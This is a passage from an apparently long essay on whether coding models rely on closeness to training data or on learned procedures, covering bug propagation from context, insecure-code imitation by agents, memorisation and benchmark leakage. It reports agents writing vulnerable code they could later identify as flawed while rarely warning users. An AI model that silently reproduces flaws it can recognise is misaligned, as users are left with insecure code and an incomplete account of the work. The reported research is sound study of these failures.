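If the examples in a prompt mainly point to a task the model already knows, their answers shouldn't have to be right. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the answers in classification and multiple-choice examples with random ones and found that performance barely fell in any of 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

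Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that models' sensitivity to wrong answers in the examples varied across experimental settings. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a harsher test that reversed every label, so that positive reviews were labeled negative and vice versa. A model that fully accepted the examples would score 0% against the true labels. Small models tended to keep to what they had learned in training. Some larger models scored well below chance, which means they had adopted the reversed rule, but GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

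A model may also abandon its usual answer without learning the new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a study of small models, 51.6% of the answers on one set of film reviews matched the reversed labels, which is about what guessing between two labels would produce.

These results suggest that almost any model writing code will pick up the layout and vocabulary of the examples in its prompt, and that stronger models will also pick up the examples' logic, which is a disadvantage if that logic is wrong.

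### Flawed code in the prompt

In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt had subtle bugs. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. The examples were complete functions for other problems, so nothing in them prevented Codex from solving the new one. The gap in performance between the two conditions grew with the size of the model. Adding a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

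*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, whether the prompt contained buggy or correct code. The gap between the two conditions widened with model size because buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code, and larger models are better at predicting that. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was better described as continuing the prompt than as trying to help the user.

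They also considered whether the buggy examples might have been too unfamiliar to the model, but thought this unlikely because they had chosen errors that are common on GitHub, such as off-by-one mistakes and single-character typos. If they were right, the two sets of examples were about equally close to the training data and differed mainly in quality. A company's code could use the most popular language and library, with conventional names, and still lead a model to produce common mistakes. Sound code in an unusual house style might well be better context than typical code with bugs. Rewriting it to look more typical would make sense only if the new version were equally sound.

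In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the flaw is in the program that the model has to finish. One problem asks whether a bank balance ever drops below zero:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op    # the original has +=
```

Suppose the beginning of a function that checks for a negative balance has a reversed sign, so that every balance is the negative of the true one. The natural next step, returning `True` if `balance < 0`, is then wrong, but testing for `balance > 0` would fix the function. Dinh and colleagues made 1,896 such beginnings by reversing an operator in correct HumanEval solutions. CodeGen, an open model with 2 billion parameters, solved 54.9% of the problems when given the correct beginning, 9.3% when given no beginning, and 3.1% when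 given the altered one. It would therefore have solved more problems by ignoring the altered code.

Imitation doesn't account for that whole drop. Some flawed beginnings are hard to complete correctly, and the model couldn't edit them. When another model first rewrote the line that looked least probable, CodeGen's score rose to 24.9%, still less than half its score with the correct beginning.

### Current assistants and agents

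CodeGen and the original Codex only continued text. Newer models have had much more post-training, but coding assistants built on them can still reproduce flaws from nearby code. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (*Comment Traps*, 2025) tested two such assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They removed a known defect from each of 1,000 Python files and asked the assistant to fill the gap. In some runs, they left the defective code nearby as a comment, so it would never execute. Because a comment can't make a correct completion harder to write, this design avoids the main problem in interpreting Dinh and colleagues' results.

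Without the defective commented-out code, the four combinations reproduced the defect in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files. Adding it raised the number of defects by 21% to 25% on average, and by as much as 58% when Copilot had the comment just below the gap. Commented-out code without the defect caused fewer defects. Deleting the second half of the defective comment weakened the effect in Copilot but did not remove it, so the assistants weren't only copying complete lines. Telling the assistants not to refer to commented-out code reduced defects by at most 22%.

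The commented-out code was an old version of the passage the assistant had to write, so an assistant could reasonably have taken it as a sign of what the programmer wanted. Many of the defects were also minor. Of the 1,000, 340 concerned maintainability and only 207 were security vulnerabilities.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence for the context view than its title suggests. When seven models completed lines that had once contained a bug, 44% of the bugs they wrote were identical to the original, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. But the original bugs came from a well-known public collection, and the models were given only the code before the faulty line, so they may have reproduced bugs memorized in training.

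Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They selected 20 known memory-safety flaws in five widely used C and C++ projects. For each flaw, they deleted the surrounding code, described what that code should do and asked an agent to write it. They prepared two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the relevant safety check, such as a test that data will fit in the space reserved for it. The task was the same in both versions. The agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw did not crash it.

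All five agents wrote secure code much less often when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of successful attempts fell by an average of 35 percentage points, with drops ranging from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The language, project and task stayed the same, so their closeness to the training data can hardly explain the difference. The agents may also have known the original code, since the projects are public. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling it in 64% of its reasoning traces, but its success rate still fell.

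The effect was much smaller when the agent had less need to look at existing code. Sun and colleagues also gave three agents 96 tasks, each to build a new web application in a folder next to finished, unrelated ones. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the context's content from that of its length. Its 145 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects, and 74 of the tasks had similar insecure code elsewhere in the project. Adding one piece of such code to the prompt raised the share of working but vulnerable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt still contained the correct safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. The gap in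 Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks was far larger, at 35 points, but they made a starker comparison, between projects in which the similar code was mostly or wholly insecure and projects in which it was mostly or wholly secure.

### Which faults spread

The worked example about careful and careless programmers implies that if a model infers that the author is generally careless, any sloppy code should lead to every kind of bug. Sun and colleagues tested this in the web tasks by choosing neighbours whose security flaws could not occur in the new application. Those neighbours caused only small and inconsistent changes, even when the prompt told the agent to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have picked up particular patterns that fitted the task, with little sign of a general drop in standards.

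Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result using a different method. They built six pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in tidiness, and ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the tidier code and 92.1% on the messier code, a negligible difference. On the tidier code it used 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure tidiness, but the finding on accuracy hardly favours their employer. The tests covered only what the programs did, so Claude Code may still have written messier code in the messier repositories.

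Context can also matter less than the context view implies, because agents don't read everything available to them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs. The code was secure in 34.5% of runs where the agent found and used the safeguard, compared with 12.7% of runs where the agent never saw it. But agents didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where they saw it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that in longer projects, agents read 84% of the relevant existing code for the first task in a series but only 35% by the fifth. Showing them the complete source of their earlier work hardly increased reuse.

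These experiments all use languages that are well represented in the models' training data. They show that context can determine which learned pattern a model writes. It is harder to tell whether context can make up for missing training data, and rare languages test this more directly.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training might break the link between bad context and bad code, since a program that repeats the bugs around it should often fail the tests used in reinforcement learning. In the formula, post-training could raise the weight on careful programmers or make the output depend less on who seems to have written the surrounding code.

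The results for agents only partly support this. When Sun and colleagues added a one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt in the secure versions of the C and C++ projects, but in only 68% of attempts in the insecure versions. Across all five agents, a gap of 11 to 32 points between the secure and insecure versions remained with either this reminder or a warning not to copy bugs. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. In the web tasks, agents that received the warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code, good or bad.

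The agents could often identify the flaws when asked, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average. The question prompted them to look for faults, so this doesn't show that they had noticed the flaw while writing. When asked why they had written the code that way, in 76% of cases they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations may not reflect what produced the code, but they are consistent with the difference between the paired projects. Unprompted, agents rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

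One plausible reason is that ordinary tests don't penalise this kind of imitation. A function without a bounds check works on every normal input, so reinforcement learning would reward it as much as a safe version unless the tests included an attack. Users also generally want new code to match the old, and training may reward that too. Sun and colleagues recommend adding many training tasks in which the existing code is vulnerable.

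Some evidence suggests that training can change how strongly a model follows its context. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning made models worse at following examples with reversed labels, and further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability. For coding agents, the missing experiment would test the same model on Sun and colleagues' paired projects before and after post-training. Their results measure how much imitation remains in finished products, but not how much post-training has already removed.

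## The case that models learn procedures that carry beyond their data

A model could in principle add two three-digit numbers by looking up the answer, but it would need to store 810,000 answers, one for each pair. The method children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. If the training text repeated the same few sums, a lookup table and the method would predict it equally well. But a large corpus keeps presenting new sums, and only the method gets those right. Variety in the data can therefore determine whether a model memorizes answers or learns a procedure, which the loss left open in the rot-13 example.

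Models can also chain procedures. A model that knows 1,000 of them, and can feed the result of any one into any other, can do a million two-step tasks. The training data need only teach the 1,000 procedures and how to chain them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds to the pressure to learn procedures, because a memorised program fails as soon as the developer changes the requirements. On the strongest version of the procedural view, a model needs to have seen the steps of a task in training, but not necessarily the whole task.

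### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such procedures in the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to each answer.

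The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which approximate the result without retraining:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its loss on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss on the document fastest, so training on the document moves the weights the opposite way. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where the total loss would rise steeply. Multiplying by ∇f converts the movement into a change in f. A score of 1 means the document raised the log-probability of the answer by 1. H is too large to compute for models of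 this size, so the researchers approximated it.

If a model answers by retrieving what it has stored, documents that contain the answer should be among the most influential. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but for only 7.4% and 0% of the reasoning questions. Missing data don't fully explain the gap. The 5 million documents included steps of the answer to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing those steps ranked below the top 500.

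Many of the documents that did rank highly showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, pages that explained the method in code or formulas reached the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions had no such overlap. Control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked it too, although some of the overlap seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

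The main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small sample of the pretraining data. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, in which case the study ranked only less important ones. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents were so plainly relevant and partly because models probably wouldn't need rare documents to multiply small numbers. They also left out the effects of fine-tuning and chose kinds of questions that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. Contrary to what they might have expected, influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, though this could be noise.

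Nearly all of this is compatible with the closeness view. The models applied a method to new numbers, but the training data contained the method. Documents that influenced answers to slope questions also generally didn't influence answers to linear equations in the same way. The study therefore supports transfer within a task, which is less than the strongest procedural view requires.

Other researchers have tested broader transfer by changing the training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract sequences generated by algorithms improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. Since the sequences carried no subject matter, the benefit can't have come from familiar facts or vocabulary. The benefit was probably selective, however, because *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*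 (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improved particular skills.

### Tasks with no published solution

A more demanding test than slopes and sums is to ask a model for a program that nobody has published. Datacurve, a company that makes training data for coding models, released a benchmark that does this, DeepSWE, in May 2026. Its 113 tasks cover 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Earlier benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro took their tasks from changes that projects had already accepted, so the solutions were public. Datacurve instead paid programmers, many of whom maintained or contributed to the projects, to write new tasks (Shi, *DeepSWE*, 2026). The average reference solution is 668 lines long.

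Agents work on the tasks without internet access, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and hand-written tests check what the finished program does, regardless of how it is built. The score is pass@1 over four runs of the full set. The May figures below come from Datacurve's launch page, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, and the later figures come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects published scores.

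| 2026 | Model | Run by | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | Datacurve | 70% |
| May | GPT-5.4 | Datacurve | 56% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Datacurve | 54% |
| May | Kimi K2.6 | Datacurve | 24% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Datacurve | 74.1% |
| September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Datacurve | 73.8% |
| September | Kimi K3 | Datacurve | 68.5% |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 79.0% |
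| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 77.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 74.3% |

Datacurve revised the grading in June but kept the tasks, and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those at launch. Settings varied between companies, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the rise from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 is much too large for settings to explain.

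The launch scores are the cleanest evidence of the set, because Datacurve has made its reference solutions public and later models may have trained on them. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, and it can't have recalled the solutions because they didn't exist when it was trained. A model can therefore perform well without recalling whole solutions, at least in popular languages and active projects.

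Low scores are harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) suggests that contamination may have inflated the first figure. But DeepSWE solutions also need 5.5 times as much code, which could be enough to make a weaker model fail. Some failures have little to do with unfamiliar material. In roughly two out of three attempts that Datacurve examined, Claude models left out part of a request with several parts. For example, a model asked to support both synchronous and asynchronous calls to a function might implement only the synchronous one.

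Stricter marking can also lower scores sharply. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, has 43% more pass-or-fail requirements than the original FrontierCode, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than version 1.1's. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on 2.0, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks in both versions come from open-source projects, so larger changes and higher standards are a likelier cause of the drops than less familiar code.

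Research problems are a stronger test than DeepSWE because nobody knows the answer when the model starts work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model behind both solved two open problems in black-hole physics during testing. The model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had published a proof decades earlier, so the formalisation shows that the model can work through a known argument in a very large number of exact steps. The black-hole results are better evidence that the model can go beyond its training data, since no document contained the solutions.

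### When known steps fail to combine

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with models whose entire training data they controlled. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on strings of letters and two operations, F1, which is the rot-13 shift, and F2, which moves the first letter to the end. Given `APPL` and told to apply F1 and then F2, the model should write `NCCY` as its intermediate step and `CCYN` as its answer.

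The models were right 100% of the time on combinations of operations from the training data. The researchers then left one combination out of training. For example, a model might train on F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice, and then be tested on F1 twice. Its training had included each operation in each position, but it got the whole chain right in only 0.01% of cases. When the test included an operation missing from training, the score was zero.

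When asked to apply F1 twice, the model wrote the intermediate step correctly every time. It then tended to continue as if the second instruction were F2, as in the most similar chain it knew, and so got the answer wrong. When the model had trained only on F1 then F2 and was tested on F2 then F1, it got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could write out the familiar chain and still reach the correct string.

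Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Models trained only on chains of one length failed on chains of another. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also lowered accuracy, especially when the changes affected the letters or the names of the operations.

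### Scale, variety and post-training

Adding parameters did not solve the problem in this setting, since the results were similar across the whole range of sizes, though all of these models are tiny by current standards. A stronger objection than model size is that the training data had little variety. In the example above, every training chain that began with F1 continued with F2, so the model could predict its training data perfectly without reading the instruction that followed F1. Ordinary code contains thousands of operations in countless orders, and a model that ignored instructions there would have a higher training loss. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a third operation, which reverses the string, and in two similar tests the models got 6.7% and 9.2% of the chains right. Each of those models still trained on only three combinations, so the experiments don't show what happens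 when there are hundreds.

Fine-tuning quickly fixed the failure, even though the unseen combination made up only about 1.5 in every 10,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues see this as more evidence that performance follows the training data. It fits equally well with the view that models learn procedures, because a model that had already learned both operations would need only a few examples to show that they can occur in that order.

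The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter strings, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and found similar trends. So broad pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will combine the steps of a task it has just learned. But both models had to learn what F1 and F2 meant from the same narrow set of examples, and a programmer would normally provide definitions:

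```python
def f1(s):
    return "".join(chr((ord(c) - 65 + 13) % 26 + 65) for c in s)

def f2(s):
    return s[1:] + s[:1]

print(f1(f1("APPL")))    # APPL
```

Once the operations exist as functions, composing them takes one line of code, and the computer does the work that the small models got wrong. A coding agent can write and run such a program, just as the agents in the Brainfuck tests wrote Python that generated the code they needed. The mirage experiment measures what a model can do alone, in one pass, with rules it had to infer.

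The experiment also didn't test whether reinforcement learning can teach new combinations. The models learned by imitating worked chains, whereas reinforcement learning can reward any chain that reaches the right answer. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition applied more reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7, which had already had a good deal. The resulting model, SWE-1.7, scored 42.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 30.1% for Kimi K2.7 Code, and 81.5% against 72.7% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. These gains are large, but we can't tell from them which of the two views is right. The extra training may have taught general methods of debugging and planning, or it may have added more tasks like those in the tests, and it could easily have done both.

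### The claim that new results recombine familiar methods

Defenders of the closeness view can reasonably reply that DeepSWE's tasks still resemble training data. The tasks include adding configuration files to a command-line tool, and adding comparison and three-way merging to a library that handles XML, a common format for structured data. The requests are new, but programmers have written configuration readers and merge tools many times. Every project in the benchmark has more than 500 stars on GitHub, and all five languages are widely used. Altering the tasks inside these projects is one way to test how much that familiarity matters. The same reply can apply to the black-hole results, since a solution to an open problem may still combine standard techniques in a new way, as most human research does.

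But this answer can be given for any result. Any program breaks down into loops, conditions and function calls, all of which are abundant in the training data. If a success counts as "in distribution" because its parts were familiar, and a failure counts as "out of distribution" because the whole was not, no result could contradict the claim. Cherny's expectation that most mainstream codebases would soon be close enough has the same weakness, unless someone says beforehand which codebases are close. The procedural view has a similar problem if every failure is explained as a procedure the model hadn't learned yet. For example, on Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses ten tasks from private company code, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. One side can blame the unfamiliar code and the other can blame the difficulty of billing and tax rules, and the score alone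 doesn't favor either explanation.

Mathematics doesn't remove the problem by itself. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on the average loss a model can have on test questions:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

B is the largest possible loss on any question. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Δ is therefore 1 if the test consists only of applying F1 twice and the model never trained on that, or if the test uses operations the model has never encountered. In both cases the bound is at least 2B, but the loss can't exceed B anyway. The theorem is correct, but for any wholly new combination it is consistent with both perfect success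 and complete failure.

### A measure fixed in advance

Researchers can test the closeness claim only if they score each task's distance from the training data before seeing how the model does on it. Zhao and colleagues propose three distance scores. For tasks, they count the letters that are new in their positions, the operations that are new and whether the combination is new, then add these up with a weight for each. Anyone with the training data can calculate this score in advance, provided they also choose the weights in advance. For format, they compare the question with the most similar training prompt, using numerical representations of the text. Their score for length, however, is calculated from the model's extra error at that length, so it can't be used to predict that error. The plain difference in length would be a better choice.

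For code, the most important choice in defining closeness is whether it refers to the parts of a program or to the whole. Suppose that 10,000 files in the training data use a certain date library and 10,000 use a certain compression library, but none use both, and a new task needs both. If closeness means familiar parts, the task is close and the model should do well, which the procedural view also predicts. If closeness means familiar wholes, the task is far away and the model should do much worse than on an equally hard task whose libraries often appear together. Only the second definition leads to a prediction that conflicts with the procedural view, and the 0.01% result supports that prediction for small models.

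A fair test would therefore fix the size of a part, such as one library function or one named algorithm, since even the strangest program is made of familiar tokens. It would count how often those parts, and pairs of them, appear in pretraining and post-training. It would also match tasks for difficulty by a measure other than the model's own score, such as the time skilled programmers need. If the closeness view is right about whole programs, accuracy should be lower on rare pairs than on common ones. Equal accuracy would show that this version is wrong, while a sharp drop on rare pairs made of common parts would show that the strong procedural view is wrong.

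Only the developers could run this test on the leading commercial models, but other researchers could run it on a model whose full training data are public. Counting library calls would also take far less computation than the method Ruis and colleagues used, which needs about as much computation to rank the whole pretraining set for a single question as it takes to pretrain the model.

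## How much of the success on known tasks is recall

If a model's training data contained a task and its solution, the model may pass the tests just by reproducing that solution. Such recall is the most extreme way that closeness to the training data can help, but it doesn't help someone with a private codebase, whose problems have no published answers. Many benchmarks consist of public code, so part of a model's score on them may not carry over to new, equally hard tasks.

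### Verbatim, functional and counterfactual memorisation

To test for verbatim memorisation, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the same text. If they allow small differences, they call a match near-verbatim. This kind of check can miss copied code, because two programs can do the same thing without sharing much text. Suppose the training data contained a company's shipping charges:

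```python
def shipping(kg, region):
    if region == "north":
        return 4.20 + 1.15 * kg
    return 3.80 + 0.95 * kg
```

A model might later write this instead:

```python
RATES = {"north": (4.20, 1.15)}

def shipping(kg, region):
    base, rate = RATES.get(region, (3.80, 0.95))
    return base + rate * kg
```

The two functions look different but return the same charges. Researchers call it functional memorisation when a model reproduces the behaviour of its training code but not the text.

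A match doesn't prove memorisation, however. Almost any code model asked for a function that adds up a list of prices will write the same one-line program, whether or not it trained on a particular file that contains it. To identify recall, researchers need to know what the model would have written without that example in its training data. They call an example counterfactually memorised if a model that trained on it reproduces it, while an otherwise identical model that never trained on it does not. The shipping function meets this definition because nothing in its name or arguments would lead a model to 4.20 and 1.15, but the price function doesn't because both models would write it.

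### Comparing models with and without the example

Retraining a large model for every example would take too much compute, so *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier copies of the same models instead. It covers four open models whose developers had published copies from before and after a late stage of training: StarCoder, CrystalCoder, and OLMo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The later copy of each model had trained on the code from that stage, and the earlier copy served as the comparison model.

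They extracted functions of 10 to 50 lines from the late-stage data and used another language model to select those with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules. Most of the datasets yielded 5,000 such functions. Both copies of each model then received a function's name, its arguments and some of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do.

A coding agent ran the original function and both models' versions on about ten inputs and compared the results. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

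1. The later copy's version gave the same result as the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Its text was not a near-verbatim match. They required a score below 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share.
3. The comparison model's version did not reach 80%.

By this standard, the models had functionally memorised 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and the dataset. The same kind of comparison gave a near-verbatim memorisation rate of 0.3% to 1.0%. The two measures mostly flagged different functions. For the larger OLMo-3 model, checking the text would have missed 92% of the functions that running the code flagged. Of the near-verbatim matches, 67% did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or documentation.

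The larger OLMo-3 model wrote near-verbatim matches for 1.6% of one set of Python functions, and its comparison model did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% met the counterfactual test, so counting matches alone would have overstated memorisation about threefold.

Larger models memorised more. The rate of functional memorisation was 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters and 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion version, which was trained on the same data. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had rates of 0.3% to 0.5%, but this may be partly because they wrote fewer working functions overall.

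These percentages cover only functions selected for their distinctive logic, so they don't measure how much of a model's everyday output is recall. They may be too low, because some of the code had already appeared in earlier training and the comparison model may have memorised it too. But the later copies had also trained on a great deal of other material, so some of their matches may come from greater programming skill, which would make the rates too high.

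Repetition seems to matter a lot. Python functions that the larger OLMo-3 model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the late-stage training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A model trained on 83 variants of the same rule may have learned it much as it learns any common programming pattern, so recall is hard to separate from learning here. The finding also suggests that models are more likely to recall solutions to popular benchmarks, which people copy widely, than a typical function from a single repository.

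None of this shows how much memorisation contributes to test scores. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) tested this in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* by making memorisation harder. They fine-tuned six models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on 25 recent Python repositories, with and without differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. Differential privacy greatly reduced memorisation, but pass rates did not change significantly on HumanEval or on 45 problems taken from the fine-tuning data.

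This suggests that the models' skill didn't depend much on recall, but the evidence is weak. With only six models, the statistical test Catal and colleagues used can find a significant change only if all six move in the same direction. The models also mostly memorised frequent, simple text such as software licences and import statements, and forgetting a licence doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests.

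### Small changes to the question

Most developers don't publish earlier copies of their models. The method of Djiré and colleagues, who altered benchmark questions step by step, needs only the finished model. If m₀ is the average score on the original question and mⱼ is the average after j rounds of alteration, then

sensitivity = the largest value of mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁

Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.85, 0.25 and 0.2 as the alterations accumulate, while another scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2. Both fall to 0.2, but the first has a sensitivity (the largest drop between consecutive scores) of 0.6 and the second only 0.25. The sudden drop suggests that the first model relied on the exact wording.

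Djiré and colleagues applied this measure to eight open models and 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity varied widely among models of similar size. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks, while StarCoder reached 0.8 on APPS. Sensitivity was surprisingly low on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers have often suspected of leaking into training data. It was 0.2 to 0.4 there, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program-repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have generalised from the Defects4J code instead of memorising it.

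A model with a low sensitivity score may still have trained on the answers. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found 72% of the Defects4J fixes in The Stack v2, a public collection of code that Djiré and colleagues list among StarCoder's training data. Either training on those fixes produced little memorisation or the measure failed to detect it. The measure can fail when a model does poorly on the original question, because its score then has little room to fall and its sensitivity will be low however much it has memorised.

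High sensitivity to changes in a question is also ambiguous, because it can come from missing knowledge as well as from recall. A model that handles recursion poorly might solve a problem only because the question contains a helpful phrase. If a change garbles that phrase, the model's score will drop suddenly, even if the question was never in its training data.

### HumanEval and the Anti-Hack score

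The HumanEval problems have been public since 2021. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four recent base models (models before post-training) had memorised these problems and the questions in 19 other benchmarks.

Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set with their reference answers, none of which were in the prompt. One output included the misspelling "examble" from the original HumanEval. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced both the full question and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing.

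Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems this way, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 7%. A model is very unlikely to produce as much exact text as the first two did by chance, so their results can be interpreted without a comparison model. The lower figures are less conclusive, because a model may have trained on a problem without reproducing it in this test.

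Qin and colleagues proposed the Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked question as wrong, to estimate how much leaked questions contribute to a model's score. With this scoring, ERNIE's average across the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

This correction is too harsh. If L is the share of questions that leaked, a is the model's accuracy on those questions and b is its accuracy on the rest, then

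ordinary score = L·a + (1 − L)·b

Anti-Hack score = (1 − L)·b

The score we want is L·c + (1 − L)·b, where c is the accuracy the model would have had on the leaked questions if it hadn't trained on them. The Anti-Hack score sets c to zero, which assumes the model would have failed all of them.

That assumption looks implausible for ERNIE. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% because 158 of the 164 problems had leaked, but it had solved the other six too. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, although it had correctly answered about 97% of the unleaked questions. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it answered roughly 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the rest. If c were close to b, the leaks would have added only a few points to these scores.

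But b may be too high as well, because the model may have memorised questions that it didn't reproduce exactly. HumanEval+, for example, uses the same problems as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions and more tests. Only 6% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, so the Anti-Hack correction barely lowers the model's score, even though the model could reproduce solutions to almost all the original problems. The correction can therefore lower the score too much on one benchmark and too little on another.

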